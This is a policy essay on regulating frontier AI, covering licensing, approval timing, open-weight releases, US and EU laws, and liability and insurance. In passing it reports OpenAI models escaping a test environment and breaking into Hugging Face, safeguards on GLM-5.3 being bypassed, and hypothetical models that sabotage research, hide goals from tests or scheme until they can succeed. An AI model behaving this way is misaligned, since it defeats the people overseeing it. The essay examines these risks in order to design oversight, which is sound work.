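These problems are a reason to give the approval body a deadline, require it to explain its refusals and let developers appeal. They are not a strong reason to let each developer publish whatever it likes, because the body can reverse a wrongful refusal a few months later, but nobody can reverse some releases.

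### When should a developer need approval?

A regulator could require approval before a developer trains a model, before its staff use the model internally, or before it releases the model.

Before training, there is no model to test. The regulator can examine only the planned computing power, the data, the security arrangements and the developer's record, so it will probably make many mistakes, both approving dangerous models and refusing safe ones. But a refusal at this point prevents everything that could go wrong later, including theft of the weights. It is also relatively easy to enforce, since a large training run needs thousands of chips.

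The regulator can test the model itself before the developer uses it internally. Requiring approval at this stage could keep a model that might escape or sabotage research away from the developer's own systems. A check before release would have come too late to prevent OpenAI's July incident. However, developers try out unfinished versions throughout training, so the law would need to define when internal use begins. Outsiders would also find violations hard to detect. Anthropic voluntarily takes a similar step by waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, but no outside body can veto that use.

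The regulator has the most evidence just before release, when it can also look at how the model behaved in internal use. But the finished weights already exist by then, so a developer that is refused permission to release the model can still publish them within hours, and fining the developer afterward will not undo the release.

A developer may also release a model in two steps, first as a hosted service running on computers it controls and later by publishing the weights. Moonshot began offering its Kimi K3.1 Pro model as a hosted service on October 23, 2026, and promised the weights by November 4. A regulator could approve the hosted service first and watch for misuse before the weights are published, though twelve days is a very short time for this.

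Government testing without the power to block a release did not delay Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3. British and American government testers published their results on July 23 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, although it was well behind the best American models. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while those models reached step 28.5. Moonshot published the weights four days after the assessment, according to the news site Forkast.

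The strictest review should come before a developer publishes weights, because a mistake can't be corrected afterward. For models likely to be very dangerous, requiring approval before training is a useful backup, since it doesn't depend on the developer obeying an order not to publish a model it already has.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it, ban abusers, improve its filters or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer loses all of these options when it publishes the weights. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often easily undo that training.

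Open weights also have benefits. Users can run the model privately, adapt it and keep a version that no company can change or discontinue, and researchers can study its internals. Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model to investigate the July attack. Its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a defense that stops one attack can prevent millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

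In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In August, the Chinese company Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests.

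Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could use published security fixes to attack software before users had received the updates. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, but the research group Epoch AI independently found that GLM-5.3 is good at cyberattacks.

This resembles the unilateralist's curse, since one developer thought the capability too dangerous for general release and another published it. But Zhipu may have been pursuing its own interests rather than misjudging what was good for everyone. Discussion among developers can correct an honest mistake, but it will not change a company's interests. A veto works in both cases, if it applies to the company.

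### The cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot made a more cautious choice with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material about cyberattacks from the training data while keeping general coding skills. In the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material included solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released model solved 81 percent, and the older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

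Cutting training material reduced a gain of 57 percentage points by 9.5 points. Such cuts should be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because anyone who downloads the model has to supply the missing knowledge. But hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming ability, which may be why the cuts made so little difference. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released model matched Anthropic's June model on three simulated networks.

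According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a Reuters story, Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability. The model appears to meet this standard, since Moonshot's test put it behind the best closed models and behind DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 percent. But the standard is relative, so even if every developer followed it, open-weight models could still become as dangerous as today's best closed models, only somewhat later.

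### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models as the time since a public closed model first reached the same score on a combined index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights were released. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

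Other measures give longer gaps. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on tests with public questions but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones, possibly because developers prepare for the tests they can see. These figures also leave out closed developers' unreleased models.

AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about five months after the Anthropic model it matched in AISI's tests.

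### National rules and foreign weights

An American license could not have stopped Zhipu or Moonshot from publishing these models, and neither could an American monopoly on training.

American policy has so far concentrated on who uses Chinese models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published a joint report, which finds that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models. The report describes their distribution as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, as the report's examples.

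The chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was affordable and which later cost billions of dollars to remove. They recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American alternatives. Such limits could reduce dependence on China and the risk of hidden flaws in the models. But they would do little to prevent misuse, because criminals could still download them.

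Raschka's figures give a rough idea of what each government could achieve alone. If the United States had banned new open-weight releases, the best downloadable model on December 3 would still have been Kimi K3.1 Pro. If China had banned them, it might have been Ergo, which was 84 days further behind. That difference could shrink if American open-weight models improve, as the House report recommends. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote them, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated banning open models and decided against it.

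China may be moving toward some restrictions. In October 2026 it proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities. If such controls applied to published weights, they could stop Chinese developers from releasing some dangerous models, which an American license cannot do. Binding developers in both countries would still take an international agreement.

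Like a US slowdown, American limits on public access to the strongest models could still slow Chinese developers if the House report is right that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. A single project could limit access by keeping its models to itself, and a license could impose the same limits on every developer. The effect seems modest, however, since Zhipu published a model comparable to Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic restricted access to it.

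Those four months were still useful to the defenders who had access. A national license could require every American developer to give defenders the same head start before general release. This would not need China's cooperation, but the head start would last only until foreign open-weight models caught up.

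## Can licensing and binding standards work in practice?

A veto over releases works only if some authority can tell a dangerous model from a safe one and make developers obey. The United States has no such authority for AI. Three states have passed disclosure laws, the White House relies mainly on voluntary commitments, and the bills before Congress differ greatly in what they would let the government block. Medicine and aviation have had licensing for decades, and their record gives some idea of how it might work for AI.

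### A model's path through licensing

Suppose a developer plans a model that it expects to be much better at biology than its last one. It must first find out whether the law applies. Most American laws and bills set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training computation, and the EU sets it at 10²⁵. The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, would let officials adjust the threshold as technology changes. Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) that coverage also depends on how much a company invests in AI research. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating the company rather than each model, since some dangers, such as insiders sabotaging critical systems, aren't tied to any one model.

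If the law applies, the developer writes a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases. For the biology model, the main claim might be that offering it as a hosted service won't noticeably raise the chance of an engineered epidemic. The developer could argue that the model lacks the necessary skills, that filters would stop anyone from using them, or that the model would refuse. If tests show that the model can guide a novice through the difficult steps, the first argument fails. The case then depends on the safeguards, and the developer needs evidence of how long skilled attackers take to get past them.

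An independent auditor tries to refute the argument by repeating the developer's tests, adding new ones and looking for evidence the developer left out. The regulator then approves the model, refuses it or attaches conditions. It might allow a hosted service but not downloadable weights, or forbid the developer from using the model to build its successor. ControlAI, a British campaign group, proposes automatic approval for applications that involve no significant gain in capability, which would leave the regulator more time for those that do.

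After approval, the developer reports incidents, and the regulator repeats its tests as users discover new ways around the filters. If the safety case no longer holds, the regulator can withdraw the license and the developer has to shut down or restrict the hosted service, though this achieves little once the model's weights are public.

### Permission or punishment

Binding standards can require a developer to test its model, write down its reasoning and hire an auditor, but the developer can decide when to release it without getting permission. If the developer breaks the rules, the government has to find out, prove the violation and impose a penalty, usually after the release.

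Licensing bodies and courts also treat uncertainty differently. Suppose that wrongly releasing a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as wrongly delaying a safe one, and let q be the chance that a given model is dangerous. Blocking the model is worthwhile if 99q is greater than 1 − q, that is, if q is above 1 percent. A licensing body can refuse a model with a 5 percent chance of being dangerous because the developer hasn't shown that it is safe. A court that requires the government to prove that danger is more likely than not would let that model through, along with every other model whose chance of being dangerous is between 1 and 50 percent.

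Standards, however, don't delay safe models, and they need fewer officials because the government can inspect a sample instead of deciding every case. They suit duties that an inspector can check objectively, such as securing model weights or reporting an incident on time, but they suit irreversible decisions much less well unless the penalty outweighs what the developer gains by going ahead.

### The laws in Europe and three states

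The EU's AI Act relies on binding standards. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that may pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Developers don't need the European Commission's permission to release a model, but the Commission can order them to restrict or withdraw one that is already on the market. It can also demand information, test models itself and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

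The Commission's power to fine these developers began only in August 2026, so it has had little time to build a record. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face and finds important limitations in the incident-reporting duty. It urges regulators to interpret the law by its purpose, so that similar incidents do not go unreported.

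California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to follow their published safety frameworks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer that expects to gain more than that by launching early might accept the fine, and the law does not let the state forbid the launch.

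In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach as a way to gather evidence, though they don't think SB 53 is enough. Acting too early could lock in bad rules and acting too late could leave people exposed, so the law lets companies design their own precautions and helps the government check what they say. Eleven months after the law took effect, California still has to settle basic questions about which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports.

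New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and applies from January 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois passed its own law in July 2026, which also requires outside audits (Mills, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, 2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three state laws are built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Under these laws, a state can learn a good deal about how a developer manages danger, but it can't override the developer's judgment before a release.

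### How Washington blocked two models without a licensing law

The federal government has stopped models from reaching the public. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software flaws and show how to exploit them. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

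Two weeks later the department exempted about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies that used Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Officials had used existing export law to take two leading models offline almost at once and allow them back within three weeks. This is strong evidence that the government can enforce a refusal against an American company with a hosted model, but much weaker evidence that it can make good decisions, since a rule about foreigners was an awkward way to deal with a faulty safeguard.

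The episode is also hard to reconcile with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed ten days earlier. The order set up voluntary testing of advanced models and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Yet the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." The Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published a letter the same month asking what public process and standards officials used to decide that a model was too dangerous.

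If ARI is right, American developers already work under a kind of licensing, but without published tests, deadlines or a right of appeal. A formal system might then restrain the government as well as the companies, because an official who can block a model without giving reasons can favor one developer over another. Developers also can't plan their safety work around a standard they haven't seen.

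### The White House Accord

The administration's public approach is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

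Oddly, the companies will choose their auditors a month before anyone has to state the minimum standards. The auditors could still find weak security or missing records, and their work might later become the basis for binding rules. But a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can release its model anyway without losing a license. As Gan pointed out, the Accord also sets no limit on speed.

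### What Congress could let the government stop

Some of the federal proposals would let the government examine a model before release, others would give it emergency powers, and one would let it block a release on grounds that senators haven't yet settled.

| Proposal | Who acts | What the government could stop | What it would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Department of Energy | Release of a model that has not gone through federal evaluation | Only that the developer skipped the evaluation |
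| Secure AI Act | National Security Agency (NSA) | Release before the NSA has had 21 days' access | Only that the developer withheld access |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Release without an NSA evaluation | Only that the developer withheld access |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Development or deployment | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| "Kill switch" bill | Department of Homeland Security | Continued operation of a model | An emergency, such as loss of control |
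| Senate duty-of-care draft | Federal government, with a challenge in court | Release of a model judged unsafe | Still under negotiation |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal government, through a court | A model that poses an imminent danger | Serious harm to at least 50 people or $1 billion in damage |

The bills in the first group are less like licensing than they look. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that the Secure AI Act would let the NSA examine a model but wouldn't require the agency's approval or make the developer fix anything. A developer could submit its model, be told it was dangerous and still release it on the twenty-second day. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a tougher penalty in the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced.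 The bill would fine a developer $1 million for every day it offered a model without taking part in the program.

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed proposal. As Restrepo (2026) describes it in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, a new Commerce Department official would write the minimum rules, receive incident reports and license the auditors. Large developers would publish safety frameworks, and the very largest would have to hire licensed auditors for continuing assessments. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, and three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no actual harm. Officials would therefore hear about many near misses.

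The legislation tracker BillTrack50 describes a power to suspend or restrict a model's development or deployment if the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This power is broad because it covers development, but requiring the risk to be imminent greatly limits when officials could use it. Before OpenAI's models escaped in July, an official would probably have seen only a routine test in a sealed environment. If a misaligned model quietly influenced its successor's training, the risk might not look imminent until it was too late to intervene.

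Anthropic's draft sets a similar test. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reports thresholds of 50 lives and $1 billion in property damage. The Next Web added that the government would have to prove its case in court and that the company's evaluators would not need a license. The court requirement would protect developers from abrupt orders like the one Anthropic received in June. But it is a weak safeguard against a mistaken release, because it puts the burden of proof on the government, which has less information than the developer.

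The Senate draft could come closest to giving the government a real veto over AI models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain models, subject to review in federal court. The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had published no text as of September 14, and they disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

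None of this was close to becoming law in September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees on July 23. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, had hoped for a committee vote that month and wanted to add rules on containing models during tests. The bill would override state laws on the same subjects. If Congress passed the override but gave the new regulator little money, the country could end up with weaker oversight than California has now.

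The companies want one national standard, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* proposes building it on what the three state laws have in common. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed the proposal and found that it specified the override of state law in much more detail than the measurement methods, the threshold definitions or the institutions that would assess models. These last three take the longest to build, and the rest of the system depends on them.

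### Rules for release, internal use and speed

A law that applies only at release can deal with unilateral release, but it does little about racing or misaligned models inside a company. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this criticism of the senators' bill, which would not require disclosure before a developer begins training a model or uses it internally. MIRI thinks a sufficiently capable system threatens everyone even before it is released.

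A few provisions cover developers' internal use of AI. SB 53 requires risk summaries on internal use. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier House draft, which led to the FRONTIER Act, required a developer's framework to cover decisions about internal use as well as deployment. ARI has proposed going further by making companies disclose how much AI contributes to building new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). With that information, officials could see automated research speeding up, but they would need a separate power to slow it down.

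Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project describe four forms such a power might take, roughly in order of difficulty. The simplest is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, which an auditor could check by confirming that companies use all their computing power to serve customers.

Their next option would let research continue at a limited rate. A company might have to spend at least 70 percent of its computing power on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. This avoids the weakness Gan found in rules that require only more safety work. Auditors wouldn't have to decide which experiments count as safety research, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25 percent and so would gain little by hiding capability research there.

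Alternatively, a rule could limit which models a company may use to automate its research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. This would slow the feedback from each model to the next and delay when an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. An inspector would need to know when a model finished training and what the company used it for.

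They consider their last option ideal if governments could run it well. Independent assessors would judge each company's safety case and estimate the risk from everything the company does, including internal research. The government would then set a maximum risk, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, and companies could choose how to stay below it. Companies might all agree to use a type of AI that is ten times less efficient but safer, because each would get credit for the lower risk. A company with a strong safety case could move faster.

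Such a limit has to account for the number of developers. A company that runs a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every month has an 11 percent chance of causing one within a year. If five companies do so and their risks are independent, the chance is 45 percent. To keep the total at 11 percent, the regulator would have to limit each company to about 0.2 percent a month, and nobody can measure such risks that precisely. A regulator could instead set one limit for the whole industry and divide it among the companies. But then every new license would reduce the other companies' shares, which would give established companies a reason to keep newcomers out.

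### Can anyone judge a safety case?

Lifland and colleagues themselves warn that this last option needs a lot of preparation and that incompetent or malicious officials could easily misuse it. Westover (2026) criticizes it more strongly in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, but mainly addresses a narrower version, in which auditors stop a company only when they find its case for deploying a model unconvincing.

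A system that relies on release decisions alone could overlook dangers that don't come from deployment. If a company has poor security, a foreign government might steal its methods and build the dangerous model itself. Stopping only at the edge of danger also leaves no margin for error, and a promise to stop later does little to persuade rivals to stop now. These are good objections, and Lifland and colleagues' broader version partly answers them, since its assessors would look at the company's activities as a whole.

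Westover's other main objection, which applies to both versions, is that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Assessors would have to rely on loose judgment while companies pressed them to approve the model. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* doubts that companies will produce rigorous cases for the most dangerous AI, or that they will hold back when they can't. A regulator could insist on rigorous cases, but it might then have to refuse every advanced model. If it instead accepted the best argument available, its approval might mean very little.

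Tests provide better evidence about some dangers than others. Testers can measure fairly directly whether a model can break into a practice network, or how many hours an expert needs to get around its filters. They have much less evidence about whether a model is hiding its goals, especially if it recognizes the tests. A licensing system could therefore start with misuse, where the evidence is better, and address misalignment with cruder limits on development speed and internal use.

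Expertise is also scarce. *Trust but Verify* calls for California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, and its contributors' later jobs suggest that the pool of experts is small. Since finishing their work on the report, one contributor has moved to Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI. Another contributor now works at the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports. None of this is improper, and governments need people who understand the companies. But officials who may later want a job at a developer have a reason not to offend it.

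### The drug that stayed out and the plane that got through

In September 1960, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. By law, the drug could go on sale unless the FDA objected within 60 days. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the clock. The manufacturer complained repeatedly to her superiors. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected about 10,000 children, very few of them American. In 1962, Congress changed the law to require companies to get the FDA's explicit approval and show that their drugs worked.

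Kelsey blocked thalidomide without knowing that it caused birth defects. The system worked because the company had to produce evidence that the drug was safe, and one official could keep refusing approval until it did. A regulator with imperfect evaluation methods can therefore still prevent disasters, provided that it withholds approval when in doubt.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the opposite case. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the aircraft before airlines could fly it, but the FAA delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees. The plane had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, and many FAA officials didn't learn of the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet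 might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. A 2020 House committee investigation blamed Boeing's concealment and the FAA's weak oversight, among other causes.

The FAA had all the formal authority it needed, but it failed because it depended on the applicant for information and was reluctant to act against an important national company. Both conditions would apply to AI. The MCAS change also has a close parallel in AI, since a developer can give a model new tools, retrain it or loosen its filters after the regulator has approved it. A license should therefore specify which changes invalidate the safety case.

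The FRONTIER Act's auditors would be less independent than Kelsey but more independent than Boeing's delegates. They would work for organizations separate from the developers, and the government could revoke an auditor's license if its work proved unreliable, a power supported by Fathom, a group that promotes this model. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the industry. But the developers would choose and hire their auditors, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency might get more business. Having the regulator assign auditors and pay them from a common fee would remove much of the incentive to be lenient.

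Drug approval makes patients wait for good medicines. Since 1992, companies have paid fees that support the FDA's reviewers in exchange for target dates for its decisions. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times, though the agency disputed their data. A deadline can protect a developer from endless delay, but it can also lead to hasty approvals if the regulator is short of staff.

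### Can a review keep up?

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 110 days. At that rate, task length would grow by about 14 percent during a 21-day review and by a third during a 45-day one. During the ten months that the FDA allows for a standard drug review, it would grow almost sevenfold, and a model under review might be obsolete before the regulator decided.

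A 45-day review is therefore short enough for developers to tolerate, but it would barely slow them down. Each model would reach the public 45 days later, while the company's researchers kept working on the next one. If every developer waited equally long, the delay also wouldn't change which of them was ahead. The review is useful for finding dangers and preparing defenses, but a government that wants slower development also needs one of the limits on research.

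The number of developers affects the regulator's workload more than the length of each review does. If five developers each submit a new model every two months, the regulator has 30 reviews a year and, at 45 days each, between three and four in progress at any time. A single project on the same schedule wouldn't keep one review team busy full-time. Four or five teams are not many for an agency like the FDA or FAA, so money need not be the obstacle. It is harder to find enough people who can test a frontier model and don't work for a company that makes one.

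Tests also become less useful as developers learn what they contain and models become too capable for them. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, therefore wants lawmakers to combine testing before release with reports of what goes wrong afterward. Drug regulators do this because trials miss rare side effects. Reports help less with a disaster that gives no warning, but they would have let officials learn quickly from the break-ins of 2026.

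Until the science of evaluation matures, Westover suggests barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or capping the computing power they spend on that research. An auditor can check a model's age or a share of computing power without deciding whether the model is safe, so a regulator with modest expertise could enforce such rules now. The rules would sometimes hold back harmless work, and companies would look for ways to relabel their research. But a badly set limit is easier to correct than a decision to certify an unsafe model, and the government could replace the limits with individual reviews as its assessors improved.

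## Can liability make developers careful enough?

A licensing body has to judge whether a model is safe before anyone uses it. Liability leaves that judgment to the developer, who must pay if the model harms someone. Law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that training and using frontier AI puts other people at risk. Weil was responding to three researchers who think tort law, under which people sue for injuries, should mostly fill gaps until regulations are in place.

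### Counting harm to other people

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of doing $10 billion of damage to people who never used it, so the expected harm is $100 million. A safeguard that costs $30 million would halve the risk. A developer that never pays for damage saves $30 million by leaving the safeguard out. If the developer has to pay, the safeguard saves it $50 million in expected damages and is worth buying.

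Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A court would probably fault a developer that left out this safeguard, but a developer that installed it would owe nothing if the damage happened anyway. Under strict liability, the developer pays no matter how careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, activities so dangerous that the law already makes people pay for the injuries they cause even if they took reasonable precautions.

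The two rules can lead to different decisions about whether to release a model. With the safeguard in place, the expected harm is still $50 million. A developer that expects to earn $40 million from the model will release it under a negligence rule but not under strict liability. Strict liability also covers failures that nobody knew how to prevent. A developer whose misaligned model passed every available test may well have taken reasonable care, so people the model harmed could lose a negligence case.

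### When the harm is larger than the company

A company can't pay more in damages than it owns. If a developer worth $1 trillion has a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer can expect to pay only $10 billion, or 1 percent of its worth. It would therefore turn down a $20 billion safeguard that removed the whole risk. If the catastrophe destroyed the courts or killed the people who would have sued, the developer would pay nothing. If the catastrophe would ruin the developer anyway, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to be careful.

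Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is worse for smaller companies. If five developers worth $200 billion each replaced the trillion-dollar one, each would take into account only 2 percent of a $10 trillion harm instead of 10 percent. A merger would help, but only if the merged project remained a private company. Weil (2024) points out in *The limits of liability* that governments are often immune from lawsuits and that officials respond more to political pressure than to financial loss.

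Japan had strict and unlimited liability for nuclear operators before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. The plant's owner, TEPCO, estimated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach more than 15 meters, far above the plant's defenses, but did not build higher ones in time. The law required TEPCO to hold only 120 billion yen in financial security for the site. By 2016, the government expected the disaster to cost more than 20 trillion yen, and the government had already taken control of TEPCO to keep it from collapsing.

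### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, through a form of punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's own loss. If a model caused harm that the developer could afford to compensate, but in a way that could have ended in disaster, the court would also charge the developer for the risk of that disaster.

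For example, suppose the trillion-dollar developer's model also has a 20 percent chance of a near miss that does $1 billion of damage. If a court would add $500 billion in punitive damages after a near miss, the developer's expected punitive damages are 20 percent of that, or $100 billion, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe. The developer would now buy the $20 billion safeguard.

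This works only if near misses are fairly likely, which with these numbers means a chance of at least about 10 percent. If the chance were 5 percent, the punitive damages would have to be $2 trillion, twice what the developer is worth. Weil concedes that the method fails for disasters that give no warning. These include one of the dangers that worry people most, a scheming AI that waits until it can succeed.

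A developer might also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe, as a commenter pointed out in reply to Weil's summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. For instance, it could block its agents from a few well-known websites without changing their tendency to ignore limits. Weil agreed that this was a danger and said the damages formula should give heavy weight to how much preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk. A court would then have to estimate both that effect and the chance of a catastrophe nobody has seen. If it estimated that chance at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the punitive damages in the example would fall from $500 billion to $50 billion.

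American law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 500 times the compensation. A legislature could partly avoid this problem by charging developers a fee for the risk, but that would be closer to a tax than a lawsuit.

### Compulsory insurance

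Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. An insurer adds its own money to what the developer has available to pay damages. It can also inspect developers and charge careless ones more. A developer would not be allowed to use a model that nobody will insure. Compulsory insurance would therefore be a kind of licensing in which insurers decide which models can be used, and they would lose money if they approved models too readily.

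Insurers are good at pricing the risk of accidents that happen often. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI accident seen so far, but insurers have no record of losses from which to price catastrophes. If five developers each run a 1 percent risk of catastrophe a year, there is a 78 percent chance that five years will pass without one. If each runs a 0.1 percent risk, the chance is 98 percent. An insurer could hardly tell these cases apart from five years without a catastrophe, although the fair premium in the first is ten times as high. It would have to rely on the same safety cases and tests as a regulator.

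The insurer can also go bankrupt. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion in capital at the end of 2024, far less than the $10 trillion in the example. An insurer that could never pay for the worst disasters has little reason to include them in its price. Compulsory insurance is therefore much better suited to harms of perhaps tens of billions of dollars than to a disaster that ends civilization.

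### The nuclear bargain

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private companies would not build nuclear plants because an accident could bankrupt them and insurers would cover only $60 million. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance and limited what they could owe. Today, the first $500 million comes from the plant's own insurance. If the damage is greater, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million for each reactor. Operators owe nothing beyond the resulting total of about $16 billion, and Congress must then decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

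The shared second layer, which encouraged utilities to support INPO's inspections, also makes more money available to victims than many operators could pay alone. But no true catastrophe has tested the law. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million, well within the first layer.

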